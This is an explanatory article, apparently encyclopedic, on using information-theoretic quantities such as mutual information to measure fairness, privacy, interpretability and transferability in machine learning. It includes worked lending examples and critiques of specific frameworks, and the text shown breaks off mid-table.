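# Information-theoretic measures for trustworthy-AI principles in machine learning, and their limits

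## What trustworthy-AI guidelines ask for and what information theory measures

In policy and research, "trustworthy AI" usually means AI systems that obey the law, respect a set of ethical principles and work reliably. Since about 2017, governments, companies and academic groups have published many guidelines listing those principles, and most include fairness, privacy, robustness and transparency. Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty, and how much one thing reveals about another, in units such as bits. Claude Shannon founded it in 1948 to study communication over noisy channels. Some machine-learning researchers now use its quantities to put numbers on the principles, so that engineers can train models to improve those numbers and auditors can check them.

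The guidelines contain no numerical measures of their principles, but a team that has to make its loan model fair needs to know which of two versions is fairer, and by how much. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025) write in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* that the guidelines cover the whole subject but offer no technique for quantifying trustworthiness, while the technical tools quantify single aspects and leave out the rest. Kumar, Moser and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Evaluation of Privacy-Leakage, Interpretability, and Transferability for Trustworthy AI*, also criticize the principles as too general to guide practice. In 2025, *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* still called the step from the European list to concrete development requirements "challenging".

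### Seven requirements and five principles

*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, sets out seven requirements. The European Commission published it after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. Researchers have tried to express parts of five of the requirements in bits.

| Requirement | What the guidelines ask for | What researchers have tried to measure in bits |
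| --- | --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | AI that empowers people to make informed decisions, under human supervision | How far a person's actions influence what happens next |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security, accuracy, reliability, a fallback plan | How much of its input a model retains; how uncertain its answers are |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy, good data, legitimate access to it | What a data release or a model reveals about private data |
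| Transparency | Traceability, explanations suited to the audience, notice that one is dealing with an AI | What an explanation reveals about the model's output |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias, access for all, involvement of those affected | What a decision reveals about a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Benefit to everyone, future generations included; sustainability | Nothing in common use |
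| Accountability | Responsibility, auditability, redress | Nothing in common use |

Even in the rows with an entry, information theory measures only part of the requirement. It cannot measure whether a lender consulted disabled customers when it designed its application form. Accountability cannot be measured this way either, because it concerns who answers for an outcome and what the injured party can do about it, and a probability distribution describes neither. Well-being is hard to define even in words. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) had experts review 37 engineering requirements that a software tool had generated for two open-source systems and linked to the seven trustworthy-AI requirements. For 36 of the 37, most of the experts accepted every link. Societal and environmental well-being came up only twice in the sample, and at least one expert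 objected each time.

Papademas and colleagues compared ten earlier reviews of AI principles, the largest of which covered 200 documents, and found a recurring counterpart for each of the seven requirements. Ferrario (2026) notes in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that the EU AI Act of 2024 takes the guidelines into account. In 2020 the expert group turned them into a self-assessment checklist, which has questions for developers to answer but no quantity to compute.

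Some of the technical literature starts from an older and shorter list. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, gathered 47 principles from six documents and condensed them into five. Four come from medical ethics:

- beneficence, which means promoting well-being, preserving dignity and sustaining the planet;
- non-maleficence, or avoiding harm, with privacy and security as the main concerns;
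- autonomy, under which people keep the power to decide which decisions they hand over to machines;
- justice, which covers the removal of unfair discrimination, shared benefits and the prevention of new harms.

They added a further principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how the system works) with accountability (who is responsible for how it works). Attempts to measure these principles in bits mostly address non-maleficence, justice and the intelligibility half of explicability. Floridi and colleagues also recommended developing agreed metrics for a "trust comparison index" that buyers could read alongside a product's price.

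### The quantities, with one example

Suppose a lender receives applications from two groups of equal size and approves 60% of applicants in group 1 and 40% in group 2. Let A be an applicant's group and D the decision. The question is how strongly the decision is related to the group. The definitions below are standard, and *Information Theory* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2023) develops them in full.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable's value:

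H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values x, and p(x) is the probability of each. Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithms are to base 2, or in nats (about 1.44 bits each) if they are natural logarithms. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. H(0.6) is shorthand for the entropy of a two-valued variable when one value has probability 0.6. The lender approves half of the applicants across both groups, so H(D) = H(0.5) = 1 bit.

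Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about one variable after one learns another:

H(D|A) = Σ p(a) H(D|A = a)

Within group 1 the approval rate is 0.6, and the uncertainty about a decision is

H(0.6) = −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971 bits.

Within group 2 the rate is 0.4, so the same two terms appear in the other order and the result is again 0.971 bits. The average over the two groups is therefore 0.971 bits.

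Mutual information is the difference between the two, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the average uncertainty about the other:

I(A;D) = H(D) − H(D|A) = 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits

Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing the decision reduces uncertainty about the group by as much as knowing the group reduces uncertainty about the decision. Suppose an observer assigns probabilities to each applicant's possible groups and receives a penalty of −log₂ of the probability assigned to the true one. Without the decision, the observer does best by assigning 50% to each group, for a penalty of 1 bit. With the decision, the observer does best by assigning 60% to the likelier group, for an average penalty of 0.971 bits. The difference of 0.029 bits per applicant is the mutual information.

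A second route to the same number goes through the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution p lies from a reference distribution q:

D_KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

It is never negative, it is zero only when p and q coincide, and it generally changes if p and q trade roles. Mutual information is the divergence of the actual joint distribution from the one that would hold if the two variables were independent. Among all the lender's applicants, 30% are approvals in group 1, 20% are refusals in group 1, 20% are approvals in group 2 and 30% are refusals in group 2. Under independence each share would be 25%. So

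I(A;D) = 0.6 log₂ (0.30/0.25) + 0.4 log₂ (0.20/0.25) = 0.158 − 0.129 = 0.029 bits.

If the lender instead approves 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 2, the overall approval rate is still one half and H(D) is still 1 bit. The conditional entropy is still 0.971 bits, so the mutual information is again 0.029 bits, although the disadvantage has moved from group 2 to group 1. Mutual information depends on how strongly two variables are associated and does not depend on what their values mean, so a regulator who receives only the figure of 0.029 cannot tell which group the lender disfavours.

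This insensitivity to labels can do more damage when the requirement is human agency. For that requirement, researchers have proposed empowerment, the maximum possible mutual information between a person's actions and the states that follow. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an assistant with an objective of this kind, which is to raise the mutual information between a human's actions and future states. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, study a related measure, the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events. Suppose a panel has four buttons for four equally likely goals. If every button works, the outcome identifies the goal, and the mutual information is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the panel is rewired so that each button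 produces its neighbour's outcome, the outcome still identifies the goal and the mutual information is still 2 bits, but nobody gets what they wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that, in general, relabelling leaves the mutual information unchanged and can reduce every probability of success to zero. Empowerment has another fault, because an assistant that maximises it may prefer a panel with wide influence over things that no goal depends on.

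Conditional mutual information is what two variables still share once one knows a third:

I(A;D|Z) = H(D|Z) − H(D|A,Z)

Let Z be the applicant's income, high or low. Suppose the lender approves 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners, whatever their group, and that two thirds of group 1 but only one third of group 2 are high earners. The approval rates are then 60% and 40%, so I(A;D) is 0.029 bits as before. But among applicants with the same income, group makes no difference to approval, so I(A;D|Z) is zero. Conversely, suppose incomes are evenly split in both groups, and a lender approves all the high earners in group 1, all the low earners in group 2, and no one else. It approves half of each group, so I(A;D) is zero, but I(A;D|Z) is one bit. Which measure matters depends on whether income is a legitimate ground for refusing a loan, which is a question of law and ethics.

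The data-processing inequality is the theorem that processing cannot add information about a source. If D depends on A only through an intermediate variable X, then

I(A;D) ≤ I(A;X)

The first lender, who looks only at income, illustrates the theorem. Income carries 1 − H(1/3) = 0.082 bits about the group, and the decision, which the lender derives from income, carries 0.029. No decision rule based on income alone could make the decision carry more than 0.082 bits about the group. Designers of fair and private systems rely heavily on this theorem because it guarantees that a limit on what a model's internal representation (its transformed version of the input) reveals also applies to every later use of that representation.

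Entropy needs more care with continuous quantities such as an income in euros. Its counterpart there, differential entropy, replaces the sum with an integral over the probability density f:

h(X) = −∫ f(x) log₂ f(x) dx

For loan requests spread evenly over a range of €10,000, differential entropy is log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits if the unit is one euro, 3.3 bits if it is a thousand euros and −3.3 bits if it is a hundred thousand. Differential entropy still orders distributions by spread as long as the units stay fixed, but it no longer counts anything, and a negative value does not mean less than no uncertainty. Mutual information does not depend on the units, because changing them shifts h(X) and h(X|Y) by the same amount, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

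### Why mutual information attracts

Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent, and many of the principles, when written mathematically, require something close to independence. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) puts several of them in a common form. Fairness requires a model's behaviour to stay the same when a protected attribute changes, robustness when the environment changes, and privacy when one person's record enters or leaves the training data. This partly explains why the same measure of dependence is used for different principles. The match is loose, because the paper defines these requirements by what would happen under an intervention to change the attribute, while mutual information measures only association in the data. For the lender who looks only at income, changing an applicant's group without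 changing their income would change no decision, but the mutual information would still be 0.029 bits.

Correlation, the more familiar measure, is often zero even when two variables are strongly dependent. Take three age bands of equal size, coded −1, 0 and 1, and a lender that approves only the middle one. The correlation between age and approval is zero because the lender treats the youngest and oldest bands the same. The mutual information is 0.918 bits, which is all the uncertainty about the decision. Mutual information also works unchanged for any number of groups, which helps an auditor who has to examine a dozen ethnic categories at once.

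The last attraction is practical. Most machine learning works by picking, from a large set of candidate rules, the one with the smallest average error on the training data. Pfau and Jung (2024), in *Engineering Trustworthy AI*, go through the seven requirements and ask how each should shape the data, the set of candidates and the error measure. One of their tools is a penalty: training minimises

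average error + α × penalty

where α sets the weight of the penalty. With the mutual information between group and decision in that place, training trades accuracy against dependence. Suppose one lending rule has an average error of 0.300 and a mutual information of 0.029 bits, and another has 0.310 and 0.001. With α = 0.1 the first rule wins, 0.303 to 0.310. With α = 1 the second does, 0.311 to 0.329. The change comes at an α of about 0.36, and no theorem says on which side of it a lender should be.

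Convenience is a major reason for using information-theoretic measures. *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (2020) uses mutual information mainly because it is tractable, but also because it connects the two problems, and acknowledges that it has caveats as a measure of either. The approach is now taught in at least one university course, McMaster's *Information-Theoretic Methods in Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), which presents privacy, fairness and interpretability as objectives to formulate with these tools.

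### Five choices behind every number

Turning a principle into a figure such as 0.029 bits requires five choices. They are easy to overlook in the loan example because each one seems natural.

1. Which principle should the number serve? Here it is non-discrimination, which is only a part of the fairness requirement.
2. Which variables stand for it? The example uses recorded group and approval. Interest rates, or the reasons people never applied, would give another picture.
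3. Which quantity relates the variables? Mutual information gives 0.029 bits, and conditional mutual information given income may give zero.
4. Which estimator computes it? The example simply assumed the true rates. A real auditor has a finite sample and can insert the observed frequencies into the formula, which gives a plug-in estimate. For a representation made of hundreds of continuous numbers that is hopeless, and researchers turn to a variational bound, a computable upper or lower limit that replaces the unknown distribution with a learned one.
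5. Which threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable? The guidelines set none.

Setting the threshold is hard because a score is difficult to interpret without knowing the metric's range. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, report that researchers have used more than 30 fairness metrics for recommender systems, some of them based on entropy. Many have an unknown range, or extremes that no input can reach. A score of 0.5 is halfway up a scale from 0 to 1, but two-thirds of the way up if the real range is 0.3 to 0.6. Some metrics give scores near zero however unfair the system is. Rampisela and colleagues advise checking any metric's range, which inputs produce the extremes and how sensitively it responds in between.

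Mutual information has clear bounds, but its sensitivity is more problematic. It is at its minimum of zero when the variables are independent, and it can never exceed the entropy of either variable.

| Approval rates, group 1 and group 2 | Group 2's share of applicants | Gap in percentage points | Mutual information in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 100 | 1.000 |
| 60% and 40% | 50% | 20 | 0.029 |
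| 55% and 45% | 50% | 10 | 0.007 |
| 20% and 0% | 50% | 20 | 0.108 |
| 60% and 40% | 10% | 20 | 0.011 |

Near the middle of the scale, the figure grows with the square of the gap, so halving the gap from 20 points to 10 cuts it to a quarter. This is why a difference that would alarm most people comes out at 3% of the maximum. The same 20-point gap yields nearly four times as many bits when one group gets no loans. The figure also falls when the disadvantaged group is small, because fewer of the decisions involve its members. Under a limit of 0.02 bits, a lender with two groups of equal size would fail, and one whose disadvantaged applicants make up a tenth of the total would pass, though both approve 60% of the advantaged group and 40% of the disadvantaged group.

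## A 2021 framework that measures privacy, interpretability and transferability together

In 2021 Kumar and colleagues, four researchers at the Software Competence Center Hagenberg in Austria, proposed a framework intended to put all five of Floridi and colleagues' principles into practice. They argued that techniques existed for each principle separately, but that nobody had combined them. They named one or two machine learning problems for each principle and a technique for each problem, but gave measures for only some of the problems.

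| Principle | Problem | Technique | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beneficence | Large, high-quality training data are scarce | Transfer learning | Transferability |
| Beneficence | Trained models are intellectual property and few people can get them | Federated learning | None |
| Non-maleficence | Training data leak private information | Privacy-preserving release of data | Privacy leakage |
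| Non-maleficence | Model parameters and outputs leak private information | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Privacy leakage, indirectly |
| Autonomy | Users cannot tell how uncertain a model is, and so how much to leave to it | Analytical estimates of uncertainty | None |
| Justice | Training data are biased towards certain groups | Federated learning | None |
| Explicability | Users cannot understand how a model works | Interpretable models | Interpretability |

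Some of the principles are much narrower in the second column than in the first. Beneficence goes from covering well-being, dignity and the planet to covering a shortage of data and models, and autonomy goes from the question of who decides to error bars. The framework's statistical model can produce error bars, but the experimental results include none.

Of the five principles, the framework handles justice worst. Its only remedy is federated learning, in which several data owners train a shared model without pooling their data. More owners may well mean more varied data, but a lender could train a model this way and still approve 60% of one group and 40% of another, and the disparity would not change any score in the framework. None of the experiments uses federated learning, and the journal version, *An Information Theoretic Approach to Privacy-Preserving Interpretable and Transferable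 Learning* (2023), leaves it to future work. The preprint referred to all five principles, but the journal version aims only to take account of the "privacy, interpretability, and transferability aspects" of trustworthy AI.

### One formula with three uses

All three scores have the same form, which Kumar and colleagues call information leakage:

IL = I(t;x) − H(t)

Here t is something one might want to recover and x is what one can observe. By the definition of mutual information, the score equals −H(t|x), the negative of the remaining uncertainty about t, so a higher score means that t is easier to recover. Subtracting H(t) does not affect comparisons between different ways of producing x from t, because H(t) is the same for all of them. It also avoids having to estimate H(t), which is hard when t consists of hundreds of numbers.

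For the lender whose decisions carry 0.029 bits about an applicant's group, the score would be 0.029 − 1 = −0.971 bits. Decisions that revealed nothing about the group would score −1, and decisions that fully revealed it would score 0. For any variable t with a finite set of values, the score ranges from −H(t) to 0.

The framework is built around transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned from one body of data (the source domain) on another (the target domain). The source data are private and the target data are not. For each class, such as each digit in a set of handwritten digits, the framework trains an autoencoder, a model that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. It assigns a new input to the class whose autoencoder reconstructs it best. The three scores are:

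- **Privacy leakage.** t is the private information in the source data, and x is the source data after the addition of noise. Lower is better.
- **Interpretability.** t is a set of "interpretable parameters", quantities that mean something to a person, and x is again the noisy source data. Higher is better.
- **Transferability.** t is a target input as the source autoencoder reconstructs it, and x is the same input as the target autoencoder reconstructs it. Higher is better.

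The stated aim of the interpretability definition was to measure how much a model's outputs or internal activations reveal about the interpretable parameters, but the formula contains only the data and those parameters. Two classifiers trained on the same noisy data would therefore get the same score, even if one were easy to understand and the other impossible.

### The units problem

When t is continuous, H(t) is a differential entropy, and the score inherits its dependence on units. An example that Kumar and colleagues use to check their algorithm shows how large the effect can be. In it, t consists of ten independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance 5, and x is t plus Gaussian noise. If the noise also has variance 5, then in nats

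I(t;x) = 5 ln(1 + 5/5) = 3.47

h(t) = 5 ln(2πe × 5) = 22.24

and the score is 3.47 − 22.24 = −18.77.

Now suppose that the ten numbers are lengths in centimetres, and that somebody records t in another unit.

| Unit for t | Mutual information | Differential entropy of t | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centimetres | 3.47 | 22.24 | −18.77 |
| Millimetres | 3.47 | 45.26 | −41.80 |
| Decimetres | 3.47 | −0.79 | 4.26 |

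An observer of x learns the same amount about the lengths in all three rows, but the score changes by 23 nats from one row to the next. That is nearly seven times the mutual information, and the score's sign also changes.

The score can still be used to rank two amounts of noise on the same data in the same units, because h(t) cancels and the difference between the scores equals the difference in mutual information. Its inventors mainly intended this use. But a regulator could not set one limit on the score for two different datasets, and a single score cannot be interpreted without h(t), which the paper does not report for its experiments on real data.

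### How the noise and the estimate work

The framework protects privacy in a separate step at the start, which adds random noise to every number in the source data. It does not train any model to lower its leakage score. The noise mechanism and the transfer method come from a companion paper, *Differentially Private Transferrable Deep Learning with Membership-Mappings* (2021). The noise is meant to provide differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how far one person's record can change the probability of any output. A parameter ε sets the limit, and smaller values are stricter. The average size of the noise is very nearly d/ε, where d is the size of the change in the data that the guarantee has to cover.

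The experiments set d to 1. For images whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), ε = 0.1 means adding noise with an average size of about 10, ten times the full range of a pixel. But the ε guarantee covers only a total change of 1, such as one pixel going from black to white. If two images differ by a hundred such pixels, the guaranteed limit for swapping one for the other is 100ε, so a whole image gets much weaker protection than the reported ε suggests.

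The scores come afterwards. Computing them exactly would require the probability of t given x, which is unknown for real data, so Kumar and colleagues learn a model that works backwards from x to t:

1. A clustering algorithm picks up to 1,000 reference points among the observed values of x.
2. The model describes each x by its similarity to every reference point, and predicts t as a weighted sum of those similarities plus Gaussian noise.
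3. The model keeps a probability distribution, q, over the possible weights θ and noise levels γ. An iterative procedure adjusts q to make the score as high as it can.
4. Averages over the available samples stand in for averages over the unknown true distribution.

The procedure relies on an identity:

ln p(t|x) = L(q) + D_KL(q ‖ p(θ,γ|t,x))

The algorithm can compute L(q) but not the divergence. A divergence is never negative, so L(q) is at most ln p(t|x) and its average is a lower bound on the score. The reported figure is the highest value of this bound that the algorithm finds.

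The estimates closely followed the exact values in the ten-number example, which used 1,000 simulated samples at each noise level. This is an easy test, though, because the data are Gaussian and the model assumes Gaussian noise.

A lower bound is the cautious choice for interpretability and transferability, where the risk is claiming too much, but for privacy it can understate the leakage. If the model is poor at recovering private data, the leakage score is low, even though an attacker with a better model could recover more. In one setting of the stress experiment described below, no noise is added, so the private heart rate is exactly 60 divided by the released interval between beats. For a continuous quantity, the true score is then infinite, and any finite estimate is too low. The estimate is also not a reliable lower bound, because the algorithm fits its model and computes its averages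 on the same samples, which tends to push the result up.

Someone who has to vouch for privacy would want an upper bound. *TADP-RME* (2026), which proposes a way to adapt noise to the level of trust, has one for Gaussian noise of variance σ² added to data X made of d numbers (here d is a count):

I(X;Z) ≤ (d/2) ln(1 + E‖X‖² / (dσ²))

Z is anything computed from the noisy data, and E‖X‖² is the average squared length of X. The bound requires no learned model of the attacker. In the ten-number example it gives 5 ln 2 = 3.47 nats, which equals the true value. It does not apply directly to Kumar and colleagues' experiments because their noise is not Gaussian.

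### Handwritten digits

The first experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. The 60,000 training images serve as the private source data. Of the 10,000 test images, 9,000 are the target data, with labels for only ten images of each digit, and the other 1,000 measure accuracy. Kumar and colleagues ran the method at six values of ε from 0.1 to 10 and computed the scores on 5,000 random samples. They report the models at the two ends:

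| | Lowest privacy leakage | Highest interpretability and transferability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy leakage | −50.72 | 362.83 |
| Interpretability | −2.14 | 5.44 |
| Transferability | −664.52 | 451.93 |
| Accuracy of source classifier | 0.176 | 0.995 |
| Accuracy of transfer model | 0.951 | 0.992 |

The private information here is the 784 pixel values of each image, which the researchers divided by 255. If they had kept the usual scale of 0 to 255, both leakage scores would be lower under the definition by 784 × ln 255, or 4,344 nats, at about −4,395 and −3,982.

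The interpretability score has a more basic fault. Images of digits have no meaningful parameters apart from their pixels, so the researchers used the class label, written as ten entries, one of them 1 and the rest 0. The score therefore measures how well one can tell which digit an image shows, and knowing the digit doesn't explain how the model identified it. As the researchers point out, the score unsurprisingly rises with the accuracy of the source classifier.

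The score of 5.44 is also impossible for a label. With ten digits, H(t) is at most ln 10 = 2.30 nats, so the true score must lie between −2.30 and 0. The algorithm probably exceeds this range because it treats the label's ten entries as continuous Gaussian quantities, whose probability densities can exceed 1. The reported minimum of −2.14 is consistent with this explanation. A Gaussian model that ignores the image and always predicts the average label has a typical error of 0.3 on each entry and scores −2.15, so at that noise level the algorithm had extracted almost no information about the digit. A score of 5.44 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.14. The two scores differ by 7.58 nats, over three times the most that any image could reveal about its label, so differences in this score are not amounts of information either.

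The researchers emphasise the transfer model's accuracy of 0.951 at the lowest leakage, where the source classifier's accuracy is only 0.176. They credit transfer learning for the improvement. But the transfer model also trains on 9,000 clean target images, 100 of them labelled, and it uses whichever of the source and target autoencoders reconstructs an input better. Because noise has almost destroyed the source data at this leakage level, the target images probably account for most of the improvement. The framework's transferability measure supports this, since it is lowest, at −664.52, for this model. A model trained on the target data alone would be a direct check, but neither version of the paper reports one. Where transferability is highest, the source classifier alone does slightly better than the transfer model.

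### Photographs of objects

In the second experiment, there is a real difference between the source and target data. It uses Office+Caltech256, which has images of ten object categories in four collections: Amazon, Caltech256, webcam and digital SLR camera. Pairing each collection as source with each of the others as target gives 12 tasks. Kumar and colleagues repeated each task on 20 random splits of the data, with three labelled target images per category and ε at 0.01, 0.1 and 1. They kept the model with the highest interpretability score and the one with the highest transferability score, and compared both with five published methods that have no privacy protection.

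The highest-transferability model came first in 6 of the 12 tasks. The strongest competitor, Invariant Latent Space (ILS), which maps both collections into a shared representation, came first in 5. The preprint concludes that the private method "performs better than even the non-private methods", and *An Information Theoretic Approach to Privacy-Preserving Interpretable and Transferable Learning* adds in its conclusion that this holds for six of the 12 tasks. Averaged over all 12, ILS scored 88.5% and the private method 88.1%. Coming that close to a non-private method is still a good result for a method that never uses the clean source data.

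Grouping the accuracies by target gives a better idea of where they come from:

| Target | Highest-transferability model, in % | ILS, in % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 92.6 from Caltech, 91.9 from SLR, 92.3 from webcam | 89.7, 88.7, 88.8 |
| Caltech | 82.6 from Amazon, 82.9 from SLR, 81.4 from webcam | 83.3, 81.4, 82.8 |
| SLR | 88.7 from Amazon, 89.1 from Caltech, 90.2 from webcam | 87.7, 86.9, 94.5 |
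| Webcam | 89.3 from Amazon, 87.7 from Caltech, 89.0 from SLR | 90.7, 91.4, 95.5 |

For a given target, changing the source changes the private method's accuracy by at most 1.6 points. ILS gains a lot when the source and target are the two sets of camera photographs, which resemble each other most, but the private method gains little or nothing. This again suggests that the private method learns mainly from the target data, which would be good for privacy but would make the experiment a weak test of transfer.

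The experiment is also a weak test of whether the scores help in choosing between models. The models that score highest on interpretability and those that score highest on transferability have the same accuracy to one decimal place in eight tasks, and their accuracy never differs by more than 0.6 points. As with the digits, the interpretable parameters are the class labels.

### Stress from heartbeats

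The third experiment is closest to a real application, and its interpretable parameters are meaningful to people. The task is to classify a person as stressed or not from 217 consecutive intervals between heartbeats, about three minutes of data. The parameters are six ratings from 0 to 100 that people gave of their own workload: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Heart rate is the private information. Kumar and colleagues took one randomly chosen person as the source and 48 others as separate targets, labelled half of each target's samples, and tried ten values of ε from 0.1 to infinity, where infinity means no noise.

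The median accuracy of the transfer model was 0.965 at the lowest leakage and 0.962 at the highest interpretability. The source classifier's was 0.341 and 0.360, worse than a coin toss. Added noise does not explain this, because the classifier at the highest interpretability leaks more and still fails. One person's heartbeats seem to predict another's stress poorly, and the transfer model's accuracy presumably comes from the labelled half of the target's own data. That accuracy may also be overstated. Each sample consists of the current interval and the 216 before it, so neighbouring samples are almost identical. If the labelled half was chosen at random, many of the test samples have a labelled near-copy. The researchers do not explain how they made the split.

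The scores do little to distinguish the two models. Median transferability rises from 292 to 773 while accuracy falls slightly. Interpretability rises by 20.45 nats, from 3.47 to 23.92, but entering the six questionnaire ratings on a scale of 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100 would alone have a larger effect, adding 6 × ln 100 = 27.6 nats.

### The case for the framework, and what followed

The argument for the framework is mostly practical. A hospital that wants to share a model has to weigh privacy against usefulness, and separate tools for the two don't show the trade-off on one curve. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Privacy-Preserving Interpretable and Transferable Learning* offers one algorithm that computes privacy, interpretability and transferability scores from samples, without knowledge of the underlying distributions. A developer can plot the scores against each other and pick the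 model that suits the application. The algorithm also returns the backward model, which for private data amounts to a simulated attacker.

The curves may be useful within one dataset, but they are less informative than they seem, because a single setting, ε, moves all the scores. On the digits, the model with the highest interpretability also has the highest leakage, so the curve mostly traces the effect of adding noise. A harder test would compare different kinds of noise to see whether one of them hides heart rate while preserving the workload ratings. The scores are all in nats, but the hospital still cannot trade one for another, because a nat of leakage about 784 pixels and a nat of interpretability about ten label entries are not comparable in value.

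The simulated attacker may be the most useful part of the framework. A patient could understand its typical error in recovering heart rate, in beats per minute, but the experiments do not report this error.

The researchers have since taken other approaches. *On Mitigating the Utility-Loss in Differentially Private Learning* (Kumar, Moser and Fischer, 2023) keeps the noise mechanism and adds a smoothing step, but it measures privacy differently and does not cite the framework. Its score concerns membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. The score compares the distribution of a model's distance function over training records with its distribution over unseen ones. A score of zero means that the two distributions coincide and the attacker gains nothing from the distance. This is a clearer reference point than anything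 on the leakage scale, although other values still depend on the units of the distance. On MNIST with ε = 16, smoothing cut the score from 0.306 to 0.055 and left accuracy at about 0.985. With ε = 1, the score was zero to five decimal places and accuracy was 0.949.

Later work also followed up on federated learning, the framework's remedy for injustice. *Operator-Theoretic Framework for Gradient-Free Federated Learning* (Kumar, Brucker and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of up to 23.7 percentage points over established methods on four text and image benchmarks. It says a good method should cope with data that differ between owners, come with error guarantees, need little communication, protect privacy and work on encrypted data, but none of these five requirements concerns discrimination between groups of people.

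Independent tests of the framework seem scarce, but others have commented on the general approach. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026), which covers removing private details from text before sending it to a cloud language model, calls mutual information the classic framework for measuring leakage. It sets aside neural estimates of mutual information because they require training for each dataset and cannot support a decision about a single message in real time. Kumar and colleagues' estimator is not a neural network, but it also needs a new fit for every dataset and noise level, and its computation grows with the cube of the number of reference points. The result is an average over all the records, so it can indicate low leakage even when a few people in the data are badly exposed.

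## Group fairness as mutual information between decisions and sensitive attributes

Justice, the principle that Kumar and colleagues' framework handled worst, has been measured in bits for longer than their work suggests. Since at least 2012, researchers have trained classifiers to reduce the mutual information between a decision and a sensitive attribute. The approach now covers several fairness criteria and many groups at once, and researchers understand its weaknesses well enough to have proposed specific fixes.

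### The Prejudice Remover

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, distinguish three causes of unfairness in a trained model. Prejudice is statistical dependence between a sensitive attribute and other variables. Underestimation occurs when a model's decisions are more unequal than its training data because the training set is small. Negative legacy is unfair sampling or labelling in the data, for instance because a bank used to turn minority applicants away without assessing them. The Prejudice Remover addresses only one form of prejudice, dependence between the sensitive attribute and the decision.

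The test data come from Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person has a high income. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women have high incomes, a gap of 19 percentage points. The gap grows to 34 points in the predictions of naive Bayes, a standard classifier. Deleting sex from the data reduces the gap only to 28 points, because other features, such as occupation, are related to sex.

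The prejudice index is the mutual information I(A;D) between the sensitive attribute A and the predicted decision D, in nats. A normalised version runs from 0 to 1:

normalised index = I(A;D) / √(H(A) H(D))

Training minimises the sum of prediction error, the index multiplied by a weight η, and a standard term that keeps the model's parameters small. Computing the index requires the approval rate in each group, which in principle means averaging over every possible input. Kamishima and colleagues instead average the model's predicted probabilities over the training records in each group.

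| Method | Accuracy | Gap, men minus women | Normalised index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.851 | 0.189 | 0.0521 |
| Prejudice Remover, η = 5 | 0.842 | 0.143 | 0.0424 |
| Prejudice Remover, η = 15 | 0.801 | 0.050 | 0.0238 |
| Prejudice Remover, η = 30 | 0.769 | 0.010 | 0.0168 |
| Two naive Bayes models | 0.813 | −0.002 | 0.0000036 |

The last row shows an older method by Calders and Verwer, which adjusts the model's probabilities directly until the gap closes. Kamishima and colleagues concede that it clearly beats the Prejudice Remover here, but argue that it raises the scores of everyone in the disadvantaged group alike, whereas the Prejudice Remover can account for individual differences such as the ability to repay a loan.

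The one-point gap and index of 0.017 at η = 30 probably don't indicate near-equality. The model's accuracy is 76.9%, only slightly above the roughly 76% that comes from predicting a low income for everyone. A model that predicted a high income for 1% of men and no women would produce the same gap and index.

The model also uses sex to make predictions, since it has separate weights for men and women. Kamishima and colleagues themselves class this as "direct prejudice". In a synthetic test, two features carry the same useful signal, but one is also shifted up by 1 in one group and down by 1 in the other. Under a strong penalty, the model learns to subtract one feature from the other and correct the result with a different constant for each group. This different treatment gives people with the same signal almost the same score, whatever their group.

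Large values of η also make training unstable, and the method cannot directly handle a continuous attribute or one with many values. AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, still includes it, with a setting for one protected attribute.

### MIFair's template

*MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several attributes, several criteria and decisions with more than two outcomes. Monnier and colleagues, who work at the telecoms company Orange and the research school EURECOM, released the preprint in April 2026 and presented the work at an IEEE conference in Granada that May.

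Their template is I(A;B), where A can combine several sensitive attributes and B is a "benefit" that depends on the fairness criterion. Below, Y is the true outcome, and Y = 1 means the applicant is qualified.

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical parity | Approval rate | I(A;D) |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rate among the qualified | I(A;D given Y = 1) |
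| Predictive equality | Approval rate among the unqualified | I(A;D given Y = 0) |
| Equalized odds | Both of the preceding rates | λ₀ I(A;D given Y = 0) + λ₁ I(A;D given Y = 1) |
| Overall accuracy equality | Share of decisions that are correct | I(A;C), where C is 1 if D = Y and 0 otherwise |

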